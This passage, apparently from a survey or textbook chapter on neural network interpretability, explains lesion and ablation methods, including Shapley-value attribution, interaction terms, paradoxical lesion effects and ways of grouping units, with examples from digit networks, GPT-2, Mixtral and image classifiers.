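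Edits can provide stronger evidence than repeated runs, because training does not optimize for successful edits. Bushnaq and colleagues took one piece that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as a colon, and changed its output so that the model would predict "o" next and complete a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. The result therefore supports their interpretation of the piece more than the method's use for editing models.

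Vigouroux and Sharkey made a similar prediction about the 12-layer model. They chose two pairs of pieces, each with one piece for numpy and one for pandas, and swapped what the two pieces in each pair write. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. They tried only these two pairs, and they describe short memorised phrases like these as a relatively easy target.

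## Scoring units that depend on one another

The usual way to score a set of units is to lesion each one while the others stay intact and take the drop in performance as its score. These scores are correct if the units' effects are additive, but wrong if some units can replace others or keep others from lowering performance. Both can happen at any granularity, and changing the granularity can expose or hide the problem.

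### Replacement and restraint

Suppose a network has three interchangeable units, A, B and C, and scores 1 on a task if at least one of them works and 0 if none does. Lesioning any one of them leaves the score at 1, as in the earlier example with two such neurons. If the units are attention heads in the same layer, lesioning the whole attention block would lower the score from 1 to 0. The coarser unit is the better choice here because it contains all the replacements.

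The coarser unit does worse when units oppose each other. Suppose connection B does harm, and connection A suppresses that harm.

| Connections left working | Score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 10 |
| A only | 10 |
| B only | 2 |
| Neither | 10 |

Lesioning connection A lowers performance by 8 points, while lesioning connection B has no effect. An analyst would conclude that the task depends on A, although the network performs just as well without A if B is also removed. Lesioning the two connections as one unit has no effect either, so the pair appears unused. Neither result shows that B causes the drop when A is lesioned alone.

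### Two lesions at once

The simplest remedy is to lesion units in pairs. Meyes and colleagues did this for the 190 pairs of neurons in the first hidden layer of their digit network, looking for pairs whose joint lesion did more damage than the two single lesions added together. The damage exceeded this sum by the most for neurons 4 and 16. Removing both neurons 12 and 19 made the network misclassify more than half of the sixes that it still recognised when only one of the two was missing. Gains in accuracy can also exceed the sum. Removing neurons 5 and 10 together raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.16 points, while removing them separately raised it by 3.14 and 0.45 points.

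Meyes and colleagues take the extra damage from removing two neurons together as a sign that the neurons redundantly represent the same features. The extra damage can also arise because accuracy records only whether each answer is right. Suppose the output for the correct digit leads its closest rival by 3, and two neurons that detect different strokes each add 2 to that lead. Removing either neuron leaves a lead of 1, so the answer is still right. Removing both leaves a lead of −1, so the answer is wrong. But each single removal reduces the lead by 2 and the joint removal reduces it by 4, so the effects on the lead simply add up. An analyst who finds extra damage in accuracy should therefore repeat the comparison on the outputs before calling two neurons redundant.

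Testing pairs also misses larger groups of units that can replace one another. In the example with three interchangeable units, lesioning any one or two of them does not reduce performance. The first hidden layer of the digit network has 1,140 groups of three neurons and about a million combinations of all sizes. Larger networks have far too many combinations to test, so an analyst needs a way to infer contributions from a sample.

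### Contributions that predict other lesions

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues proposed such a method in 2000. They lesion a varied sample of neuron combinations and search for contributions $c_i$ that predict the results:

$$\text{predicted performance} = f\Big(\sum_{i\ \text{intact}} c_i\Big)$$

Here $f$ is a curve that never decreases. The method alternates between fitting the curve to the current contributions and adjusting the contributions to the current curve. The curve lets the method handle replacement. For the three interchangeable units, each contribution can be 1/3, with a curve that is 0 at 0 and already reaches 1 at 1/3.

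They tested the method on a network of ten neurons they built by hand to mislead an analyst. Six of its neurons are active without any input, and the activity of neuron 10 counts as the performance. Some neurons are redundant, neuron 10 feeds back into the network, and neuron 8 works only if neurons 2 and 3 are both on. Single lesions did not reveal the importance of the redundant neurons 4, 5 and 6. Correlating each neuron's activity with performance gave neuron 9 a high score, although it has no effect. The new method used 64 of the 1,024 possible lesion combinations and identified all the neurons that matter. On a test set of 230 combinations, its predictions correlated with actual performance at 0.9978.

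Aharonov-Barki and colleagues also used the contributions to measure how localised a task is. Their measure is the standard deviation of the contributions divided by its largest possible value. It is 0 if all neurons contribute equally and 1 if one neuron contributes everything. Three evolved networks that controlled simulated agents scored between 0.35 and 0.56. But the measure changes with the granularity. For example, a task scores 1 if one neuron out of ten contributes everything. If the analyst then splits every neuron into two halves that contribute equally, two of the 20 units contribute one half each, and the same task scores 0.69.

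Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) presented the approach as functional contribution analysis in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*. Its predictions for combined lesions were significantly better than those based on single lesions. They also applied it to individual synapses to trace the functional backbone of an evolved network's wiring. The same procedure therefore works for both structural and parameter-level lesions.

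Its weakness is that every prediction depends on a single sum. Suppose a network has two routes for a task, one through neurons A and B and the other through C and D, and needs both neurons of either route. To predict this correctly, the summed contributions A + B and C + D must each lie above the point where the curve rises, while A + C and B + D must each lie below it. No set of contributions can satisfy both conditions, because each pair of sums adds up to the same total, A + B + C + D.

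### The Shapley value

Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, based the contributions on game theory instead. Their method, multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, scores each unit by its Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \Big[ v\big(S_i(R) \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big) \Big]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the score when only the units in the set $S$ work, $R$ runs through all $n!$ orders of the $n$ units, and $S_i(R)$ contains the units that come before unit $i$ in that order. Many orders put the same units before $i$, so the formula can also run through sets:

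$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \Big[ v\big(S \cup \{i\}\big) - v(S) \Big]$$

$N$ is the set of all units. The Shapley value is the only score that satisfies four axioms:

- Null unit: a unit that never changes the score has a value of zero.
- Symmetry: two units that always change the score by the same amount have the same value.
- Additivity: if the analyst adds two scores together, each unit's value for the total is the sum of its values for the two scores.
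- Efficiency: the values add up to the intact network's score minus the score with every unit lesioned.

Because the values are additive, a neuron's value for overall accuracy in the digit network is the average of its values for the ten digits, weighted by how often each digit occurs. A neuron that helps with most digits but hinders one still has a negative value for that digit.

Efficiency holds because restoring the units one at a time, in any order, leads from the fully lesioned network to the intact one, so the Shapley values add up to the difference between the two scores. Fakhar and Hilgetag, who call this property additivity, write that the values in their Space Invaders network add up to the intact score of 337. That would require the fully lesioned network to score zero. If it scored 148 points, as random moves do, the values would add up to 189, and a unit with a value of 80 would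 account for 42% of the total rather than 24%. An analyst who reports Shapley values as shares should therefore also measure the fully lesioned network.

Each of the three interchangeable units raises the score only when it comes first, which happens in a third of the orders, so each has a value of 1/3. The two opposed connections have only two possible orders. If A comes first, neither connection changes the score. If B comes first, it lowers the score from 10 to 2, and A then raises it by 8. Averaging over the two orders gives +4 for A and −4 for B. These values add up to zero, which matches the effect of lesioning the pair as one unit, but B now has a negative value that marks it as harmful.

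### What merging and splitting do to the values

A unit's Shapley value depends on how the analyst divides the rest of the network. If the analyst merges A and B in the first example, there are two interchangeable units instead of three. C's value then rises from 1/3 to 1/2, even though the network is unchanged and lesioning C alone still does not reduce performance. The merged unit's value is also 1/2, which is less than the combined 2/3 that A and B had as separate units.

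Splitting A can raise or lower C's value. The next table starts with two units, A and C, either of which is enough on its own, and shows the effect of splitting A into ten parts.

| Division of the network | Value of C |
|---|---|
| A as one unit, and C | 1/2 |
| Ten parts of A, any one of which is enough, and C | 1/11 |
| Ten parts of A, all of which are needed, and C | 10/11 |

In the last case, C looks ten times as important as all the parts of A together only because the analyst scored A in pieces that are useless on their own. This can easily happen when someone compares a whole attention head with single neurons.

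Merging two units gives the merged unit the sum of their values and leaves the other units' values unchanged, unless the two interact jointly with at least one other unit. The opposed connections have no third partner, so their merged value is exactly 4 − 4 = 0. The three interchangeable units do interact jointly, because whether it matters that both A and B are missing depends on C. If the values of the fine units inside a coarse unit do not add up to the coarse unit's own value, an analyst can therefore infer that some interaction involves units both inside and outside it.

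### An interaction term for pairs

Shapley values alone cannot distinguish units that replace each other from units that need each other. In the earlier example with a score of 90, two neurons had a share of 40 each whether either one was enough or both were necessary. Keinan and colleagues' method also measures interactions. For a pair of units $i$ and $j$, the interaction is

$$I_{ij} = \phi_{(ij)} - \phi_{i \mid \bar{j}} - \phi_{j \mid \bar{i}}$$

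The first term is the value of the two units merged into one. The second is the value of $i$ in a network without $j$, and the third is the value of $j$ in a network without $i$. A negative result means that the units' contributions overlap, and a positive one means that the units contribute more together than separately.

| Pair | Merged | First without second | Second without first | Interaction |
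|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neurons, either one is enough | 80 | 80 | 80 | −80 |
| Two neurons, both are needed | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Connection A, which suppresses connection B | 0 | 0 | −8 | 8 |
| Two routes: neurons on the same route | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Two routes: neurons on different routes | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/3 |

In the network with two routes, all four neurons have a value of 1/4, so the values don't show which neurons share a route. The interactions do, because they are positive for neurons on the same route and negative for neurons on different routes. But an interaction is also positive when one connection cancels another's harm, so the analyst has to look at the separate terms to distinguish this from cooperation. In those terms, the −8 shows that B is harmful without A.

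### The neuron that did not matter and its connection that did

Fakhar and Hilgetag compared single lesions with Shapley values on a network small enough to lesion exhaustively. An evolutionary algorithm designed the network's wiring and weights for playing Space Invaders. The network has 19 neurons and 51 connections. Twelve of the neurons are inputs, because a separate network compresses each frame of the game to six numbers and the player receives two frames. Six are outputs, one for each possible action, and one is neither. The network scored 337 points, far below the human average of about 1,650. Shuffling its weights lowered its score to 129, so its skill depends on more than the wiring.

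They silenced each neuron by disabling all its connections, then in a second round disabled each connection separately. Among the neurons, losing input −1 or input −9 (inputs have negative numbers) did the most harm, and losing most of the others had a negligible effect. Among the connections, losing the one from neuron 0 back to itself did the most harm. Yet losing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections, including that one, did almost no harm.

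Neuron 0 is the output for "no action", and it competes with the outputs that move the player or fire. Input −4 excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it, which normally keeps it below the others. When only the self-connection is removed, input −4 drives neuron 0 up. Output 4, one of the most frequently chosen actions, depends on input −1, which tends to be weak when input −4 is strong, so output 4 loses to neuron 0 and the player freezes. When the whole neuron is removed, input −4 can no longer excite it, and the other outputs work as before. Evolution had added the self-connection to counteract the harmful input instead of removing that input. In the example of the two opposed connections, the self-connection is A and the connection from input −4 to neuron 0 is B.

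To estimate the Shapley values, Fakhar and Hilgetag drew 1,000 random orders of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections. The self-connection had the highest value of all connections, and the connection from −4 to 0 was the only one with a large negative value. Removing that connection alone had made little difference, so it had ranked as unimportant in the single-lesion analysis. Among the neurons, neuron 0 now had the highest value and input −4 had a negative one. The most important connections therefore belonged to the most important neurons. As a check, they repeated the analysis on the same network with noise in place of the game, and no connection had a considerable value.

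They then estimated the interaction term for all 1,275 pairs of connections. The self-connection and the connection from −4 to 0 had the strongest positive interaction. Lesioning the first disrupts play, and lesioning the second as well restores it. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect, or a Sprague effect. It was first described in cats, where damage to a second brain region reversed the deficit caused by damage to the first. One theory attributes it to competition between regions that inhibit each other, and the game-playing network shows that inhibition between competing units is enough to produce it. The network cannot learn or adapt after a lesion, so neither process contributes to the effect.

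Under Fakhar and Hilgetag's formal definition, a pair of connections shows this effect if one hinders play on average when the other is missing but helps when the other works. They found several more such pairs, mostly with positive interactions. The number is uncertain because they used only 100 orders for this analysis and considered only pairs whose interaction was more than two standard deviations from the mean, a threshold they call arbitrary.

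Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how strongly each lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activity. The lesions that changed these correlations most also lowered the score most, but the changes had no such relation to the Shapley values. An analyst could easily have mistaken the match with the score for independent support for the single-lesion ranking. The correlation changes and the score drops both came from networks with one lesion each, so neither could reveal a problem that appears only when two units are missing.

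Neuron 0's high value remains unexplained. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute it to the neuron's self-connection, but silencing the neuron removes both the self-connection and the harmful input, which by their own account does no damage. The value must therefore come from combinations in which other neurons are also silenced, and the account of the brake does not cover those. The evidence for the mechanism is strong for the two connections but weaker for the neuron as a whole.

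### Values for large networks

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires measuring every combination of units, which is practical for about a dozen units. The 12 layers of GPT-2 small have 4,096 combinations. Testing them all on 1,000 prompts takes 68 minutes at 1,000 forward passes per second. Treating the attention and MLP blocks as 24 separate units raises this to 194 days.

Sampling orders takes much less computation than calculating the Shapley value exactly. The analyst draws a random order, adds or removes the units one at a time, and records each change in the score, which gives one measurement per unit. A unit's average over random orders is an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value, and the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. If a unit's measurements have a standard deviation of 40 points, 1,000 orders give a standard error of about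 1.3 points, and halving that error takes 4,000 orders.

For the game-playing network, sampling took only about twice as many games as single lesions. Fakhar and Hilgetag measured about 70,000 combinations with 16 games each, or 1.1 million games. Their 70 single lesions took 573,000 games because they repeated each one 512 times. In GPT-2 small, evaluating 1,000 orders of the 144 heads on 1,000 prompts takes 40 hours. Using a fresh random batch of ten prompts for each order reduces this to 24 minutes, and the estimates stay unbiased but become noisier. The 36,864 MLP neurons would take more than a year with all the prompts and over four days with batches of ten.

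The first versions of multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis required the network's performance under every combination of lesions, or an approximation of it. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) introduced variants that avoid this requirement and tested them on networks of up to 100 neurons that controlled agents searching for food. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) estimated values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. They set each lesioned filter to its average output and added two shortcuts to sampling.

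The first shortcut is truncation. The algorithm starts with the intact network and removes filters in a random order. Once performance falls below a threshold, it counts the effect of all the remaining filters in that order as zero. The second shortcut comes from the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each filter's value and continues to measure only the filters that might or might not belong in the top 100. With this method, most filters in a smaller network of 2,976 filters needed fewer than 10,000 samples instead of about 100,000, and the values had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from full sampling. Truncation saved close to another factor of ten.

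Inception-v3's accuracy depended heavily on a few filters. Removing the ten with the highest Shapley values lowered it from 74% to 38%, removing 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing 30 lowered it to chance. Removing 20 random filters did not change it. Ghorbani and Zou also estimated Shapley values for single classes, such as zebras and dumbbells. Removing the filters with the highest values harmed performance on the chosen class more than removing the filters that did the most harm when removed alone. This comparison somewhat favours Shapley values, because it removes many filters at once and only Shapley values take combinations into account. But disabling an ability completely also requires removing many filters at once.

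Negative values can also be useful. A network trained to recognise gender from faces correctly classified only 54.7% of Black women in a balanced set of photographs. Ghorbani and Zou computed each filter's value for accuracy on that set and silenced the filters with the most negative values. Accuracy for Black women rose to 81.9% and average accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7%, while performance on the original data dropped only slightly.

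They trained another version of this network with dropout, which switches filters off at random during training and so trains the others to compensate. Its filters' values were closer to zero, as one would expect if filters that can replace one another share the credit. Removing high-value filters harmed this version less, though removing the top 30 still ruined its performance.

*Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026), which looks for the most important neurons in a network that learns one task after another, still describes exact values as impractical to compute and uses the same kind of bandit sampling. This method reduces computation by leaving some values imprecise. It works well for finding the most important units, but an analyst who wants to claim that a particular unit contributes nothing should sample that unit fully.

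### Damaged networks and hidden mechanisms

A more basic objection than the computation required is that Shapley values mostly describe damaged networks. The second version of the formula gives the same total weight to each possible number of other working units. With 51 connections, a single lesion measures the case in which all the others are intact, and this case has a weight of only 1/51, or about 2%. About half of the weight falls on networks that have lost at least half of their other connections. Such networks may not function sensibly, and a unit's effect in them is weak evidence of its role in normal operation.

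Truncation reduces this problem. A saving of nearly a factor of ten suggests that Ghorbani and Zou's networks had usually stopped working after losing about a tenth of their filters. Almost all the measured differences between filters would then come from lightly damaged networks. To keep the network nearly intact, an analyst can also lesion each unit other than the one being scored with a probability of, say, 5%, and average the scored unit's effect over many such draws. These averages no longer add up to the network's performance, and they again give low scores to units that can replace one another. One of the three interchangeable units makes a difference only if both of the others are missing, which happens in 0.25% of the draws, so its score would be 0.0025 instead of 1/3.

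No choice of weights avoids this conflict, because an analyst can find units that could do a job only by damaging the units that normally do it. Lightly damaged networks are better evidence of how the intact network works. To claim that removing certain units will permanently remove an ability, the analyst also needs results from heavily damaged networks.

An average can also be a value that never occurs. In the second example, connection A adds either 0 or 8 points, but its Shapley value is 4. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* makes this point about paths through a network. With $k$ paths, a complete description of one path's effect includes its scores in $2^{k-1}$ contexts, one for each combination of the other paths, and the Shapley value is only their mean. Sampling already produces many of these scores, so the analyst can plot them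 without further measurements. If they form two clusters, like the 0 and the 8, the unit's effect depends on some other unit, which the analyst can identify by comparing the contexts in each cluster.

Even the full set of scores does not show how a unit works. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from one score to thousands of output pixels, tokens or logits (a model's raw scores for possible answers), giving each unit a map of what it contributes to each of them. Such a map describes a unit's effects in much more detail, but not the computation that produces them. Fakhar and Hilgetag used Shapley values to choose which two of the 51 connections to examine, but they found the brake on neuron 0 by going back to the recorded activity and seeing output 0 overtake output 4 once the self-connection was gone.

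## Forming groups to lesion together

Lesioning one unit at a time doesn't reveal abilities that several units can each supply, and there are far too many combinations of units to test them all. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form about 770 trillion groups of ten, and lesioning each group on a single prompt would take about 24,000 years at 1,000 forward passes per second. Sampling combinations gives every unit a Shapley value, but an analyst who wants to disable an ability, or to claim that a certain set of units supports it, still has to decide which units to include.

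How the analyst forms a group limits what lesioning it can show. If the group consists of the ten heads whose individual removal does the most harm, harm from removing all ten is no surprise. Every grouping method also assumes something about which units work together, and lesioning the group doesn't always test that assumption.

### Groups that the architecture provides

A layer, an attention block or the set of experts in one layer is a ready-made group. The analyst forms it without measuring anything, so the choice cannot favour a particular result. Grouping units this way assumes that units in the same place share a function. Interchangeable heads in one layer fit this assumption, but a backup head in a later layer falls outside the group.

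The score of such a group can also come from a single member, and lesioning the whole group would not reveal this. Dixit and colleagues estimated Shapley values for the experts of Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers of eight experts. They used nine tasks: three kinds of arithmetic, identifying five languages, and naming capital cities. The first layer had by far the highest average contribution, but one expert accounted for most of it. Removing that expert cut average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the other seven made no significant difference.

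### The top of a ranking

Another method is to score every unit and lesion the $k$ units with the highest scores. This assumes that the units with the highest individual scores also matter most as a group. If the scores come from lesioning one unit at a time, interchangeable units each score zero, so the group leaves them out.

Rankings also reflect chance. Suppose that none of 1,000 neurons affects a task, but each measured score has random noise with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Lesioning the top ten neurons individually will appear to lower the score by about 2.7 points each. An analyst who tests the group on the same data may mistake this for a real effect, so the ranking and the test need separate data.

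Dixit and colleagues trained a digit network with one hidden layer of 200 neurons. They trained it ten times under each of three conditions: with no penalty on large weights, with an L1 penalty (on the sum of the weights' absolute values), and with an L2 penalty (on the sum of their squares). Accuracy was above 90% in every case. They then ranked the neurons by Shapley value and removed either the top 40 or the other 160.

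| Training | Accuracy without the top 40 | Accuracy without the bottom 160 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 or L2 penalty | About chance | Unchanged |
| No penalty | 50% | Slightly lower |

Removing the bottom group does much less harm even though it contains four times as many neurons, so the number of neurons removed cannot explain the difference. Dixit and colleagues conclude that the network without a penalty spreads its computation across more neurons and is therefore more robust. Its top 40 neurons are almost sufficient but only partly necessary, because the network can still classify half of the images using the other 160.

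To measure how widely a network spreads its work, they turn each neuron's contribution $c_i$ into a share and calculate the entropy of the shares:

$$p_i = \frac{c_i^2}{\sum_j c_j^2}, \qquad D = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i$$

$D$ is 1 if all $N$ neurons contribute equally and 0 if a single neuron contributes everything. Contributions are squared, so a harmful neuron counts as much as an equally helpful one. $D$ fell as networks grew, and fell further with a penalty. Among the digits, it was highest for 9 and lowest for 1.

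Ranking neurons by the size of their weights takes less computation because it requires no lesions. Meyes and colleagues found that the distribution of a neuron's incoming weights indicated its importance in their network. Dixit and colleagues compared each neuron's Shapley value with the average absolute size of its incoming and outgoing weights. In networks trained without a penalty, the two measures were almost uncorrelated up to a size of 50 neurons, which was about the minimum needed for the task. The correlation rose in larger networks, and with an L1 penalty it was high at every size.

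Weight size is an unreliable measure of a neuron's importance because it can change without affecting what the network computes. Take the earlier neuron with incoming weights of 2 and −1, a bias of 1 and an outgoing weight of 3. Multiplying the incoming weights and the bias by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 leaves every output of the network unchanged, but raises the average size of the three weights from 2 to about 10. A penalty on large weights discourages such uneven weights, which may partly explain why weight size predicts importance better in networks trained with one.

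Dixit and colleagues ranked Mixtral's experts on arithmetic, then lesioned groups of them and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Testing on a different task keeps chance differences in the ranking from biasing the result. The intact model solved about 65% of the problems.

| Experts removed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| The lowest-ranked one | Slight rise |
| The five lowest-ranked | Drop of 4% |
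| The 70 lowest-ranked | Drop of 14% |
| One of the highest-ranked | Similar to removing the 70 lowest-ranked |
| The 40 highest-ranked | Accuracy of zero |

The ranking clearly separates the experts that the model needs from those it can lose, but it doesn't show that the top 40 specialize in mathematics. Dixit and colleagues found that experts in the first six layers contributed to all nine tasks in much the same way, and only later layers differed between arithmetic, language and facts. Removing the most important general-purpose experts may leave a model unable to write a coherent answer to anything. They also don't report lesioning 40 random experts for comparison. Calculating the ranking took almost nine days on one processor, with 1,000 random orders and weights stored at reduced precision, but testing a few random groups would have added little time.

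The value of $k$ needs a justification too. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) rank a model's edges and keep the smallest number that preserves 85% of its performance when all other edges carry values from an altered prompt. Across five models, subject-verb agreement needed 0.71% of the edges on average, while recalling the colour of an object in a list needed 3.00%. Using the same $k$ for both tasks would have put too many edges in one group or too few in the other.

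The lesion also depends on whether the analyst ranks units across the whole network or within each part. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) selects the top 1% of parameters separately in every layer and component and sets them to zero. Every layer then loses the same share, including layers that the task hardly uses. With a ranking across the whole network, some layers could lose far more than others, and depth could then explain the damage.

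Finally, the group depends on the score used to rank the units. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for language-selective neurons in 17 models by multiplying each neuron's activity by its gradient. Lesioning the Chinese-selective neurons harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models, while the results for English-selective neurons were less clear-cut. This asymmetry between the languages reversed when importance was estimated a different way. The only finding that held under both methods was that most models have some language-specific structure in identifiable places.

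### Units that respond to one thing

Analysts can also group units by what activates them. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) describes a "cat neuron" as one that is active only for images of cats. Grouping all such neurons assumes that the network uses them to recognise cats.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether selective units are important. For each unit, they took the average activity for its favourite class, $\mu_{max}$, and for all other classes, $\mu_{-max}$:

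$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

A neuron that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. Researchers silenced each unit and measured the rise in the network's loss. In a network trained on digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective filters tended to matter less. This negative correlation came almost entirely from the early layers, and the later layers showed none.

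Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance is the wrong score for a specialised unit. They lesioned filters in AlexNet, an image network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Silencing a filter that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23% on youth hostels and 15% on bedrooms. A 23-point drop in one class barely changes overall accuracy because it lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the filters in the last convolutional layer, silencing the filter lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10%.

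Removing a more selective filter did more damage to the worst-affected class. Zhou and colleagues also rotated the layer's activity onto random directions and removed these one at a time. Removing a random direction damaged individual classes less than removing a filter did, which supports using filters as units in this network.

They then built groups by repeatedly removing whichever filter most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Averaged over the classes, removing five filters reduced accuracy by about 28% and removing ten reduced it by more than 40%, while removing random sequences of filters had a negligible effect. Losing a few filters can therefore do great damage to one class. The comparison exaggerates the difference, however, because only the search chose filters for the damage they caused. A fairer test would select the filters on half of the images and measure the damage on the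 other half.

Barrett and colleagues, who include two members of the original team, accept the effect on single classes but call its correlation with selectivity relatively weak, at about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. An analyst who lesions all the cat-selective units may therefore be lesioning many unimportant units along with a few critical ones.

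Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, object to any use of single-unit lesions to test whether a property is important, because redundancy can make an important property look unimportant. They cite an experiment by Amjad and others in which single-unit lesions suggested that selectivity was useless, but cumulative lesions suggested that it helped.

In their own experiment, they add a term to the training loss that rewards or penalizes the average selectivity of a network's filters. Penalizing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2% in a network trained on Tiny ImageNet. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while lowering accuracy by only 2%. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network.

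This is strong evidence that networks do not have to learn selective filters, but little evidence about which filters an ordinary network relies on once it has learned them. AlexNet could have learned to recognise bedrooms without a bed filter, but the trained network does worse on bedrooms when that filter is removed. Selectivity is a reasonable way to pick candidates for a group if the claim concerns one class, but a poor way if it concerns overall performance.

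### Language networks in language models

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language areas with a localizer, which compares brain activity while a person reads sentences and while the person reads lists of non-words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same test to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, each 12 items long, and calculated for every unit

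$$t = \frac{\bar a_{\text{sentences}} - \bar a_{\text{non-words}}}{\sqrt{s^2_{\text{sentences}}/240 + s^2_{\text{non-words}}/240}}$$

where $\bar a$ is the unit's average activation and $s^2$ its variance. The units with the highest $t$ form the model's "language network". A unit here is one of the numbers that a transformer layer passes on to the next, so Llama-3-8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units.

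In ten models, the researchers set the top 0.125% to 1% of units to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing three random groups of the same size. Removing the top 0.125% had a large effect on tests of grammar and language understanding (a standardised difference of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units). Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with repetitions of "fool" after losing the top 1% of its units, but finished the sentence correctly after losing random units.

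The result shows that the models need these units. It is less certain that the units specialise in language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without them can't understand the question in any task. Researchers therefore can't check whether its reasoning survives, the way a neuroscientist can with a patient who has lost language but can still do arithmetic.

Hanna and colleagues suggest that the localizer may simply find outliers. Some units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and disturbing those units ruins a model's performance on any task. The objection is weaker than it looks, because $t$ stays the same if all of a unit's activations are multiplied by 20. Still, a unit with a large, nearly constant activation can get a high $t$ from a small, consistent difference between sentences and non-words.

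The random groups do not rule this out. Suppose one outlier occupies the same position in 30 of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B. A random group of 0.125% of the units then has less than a 4% chance of including any of those 30 units, and three such groups would all miss them 89% of the time. A better control would draw random units with activations as large as those of the selected ones, or exclude known outliers from both groups.

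The localizer has worked less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues used hard and easy arithmetic to find reasoning units, and stories about false beliefs and outdated photographs to find units for understanding other minds. Lesions gave the expected pattern in only some of the models. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) repeated this with 11 language models and five that also process images. They removed 1% of the units at a time and compared the effect of removing the most active units with the effects of removing the least active units and 15 random groups.

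Removing the most active units did not do significantly more harm than the controls on any of the six benchmarks. On a set of maths problems, removing the least active units did significantly more harm than removing either of the other groups. Removing the units chosen by the arithmetic localizer also harmed performance on stories about beliefs more than removing those chosen by the belief localizer. Jamaa and colleagues suggest using wider sets of stimuli and choosing units inside the layers, not only at their outputs. Zeroing may also contribute to these results, because the activations can be negative. If the "least active" units include strongly negative ones, setting them to zero is a large disturbance.

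Whether these models have a single language network may also depend on the unit of analysis. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports an overlap in units, whereas Hanna and colleagues looked for overlap in edges. They compared circuits for five tasks about the form of language, such as agreement, and five about its use, such as recalling capitals. For each pair of circuits, they divided the number of shared edges by the number of edges in at least one of the two. The median was 0.15 between two form tasks and 0.11 between a form task and a use task. Both are far above the 0.01 expected for two random circuits with 2% of the edges each, but the form tasks do not share a distinct set of edges. Form and use did separate when each circuit was run on the other tasks, as circuits for form tasks did better on other form tasks than on use tasks.

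### Clusters of activity, weights and contributions

Clustering divides all the units into groups at once, without reference to a task. To cluster by activity, the analyst records every unit on many inputs, correlates each pair and groups the units with high correlations, assuming that units that are active together work together. This puts two copies of the same detector in one group, which is useful to an analyst worried about redundancy. But it may also group detectors for sky with detectors for aeroplanes, because the two appear in the same photographs. It also tends to separate units that compete, because they are usually active at different times. The outputs of the Space Invaders network would tend to be separated for this reason, although their interaction explained the lesion results.

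Clustering by weights treats neurons as points in a graph and the absolute size of the weight between two neurons as the strength of their link. A common method, spectral clustering, looks for groups $C_1, \dots, C_m$ that make this quantity small:

$$\text{normalised cut} = \sum_{i} \frac{\text{cut}(C_i)}{\text{vol}(C_i)}$$

A group's cut is the total strength of the links that leave it, and its volume is the total strength of the links at its neurons, with links inside the group counted twice. The method divides each group's cut by its volume and adds the results. Suppose neurons A and B have a link of strength 4, C and D have a link of 4, and B and C have a link of 1. Splitting them into AB and CD gives 1/9 + 1/9 = 0.22, while splitting off A alone gives 4/4 + 4/14 = 1.29, so the method selects the even split, which has the lower sum.

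This method groups neurons using the trained weights, without running the network, so it cannot adapt the groups to a lesion score. But it assumes that strong links indicate a shared function. The rescaling that changed the neuron's average weight from 2 to 10 also changes its links, and could move it to another cluster without changing what the network does.

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Casper, Filan and others compared lesions of such clusters with lesions of random groups of the same size. They found that even clustering based on the weights alone could identify groups that were important and functionally coherent. This is evidence of some local specialisation in the networks they examined, but a group can be more important and coherent than random groups without being a self-contained module.

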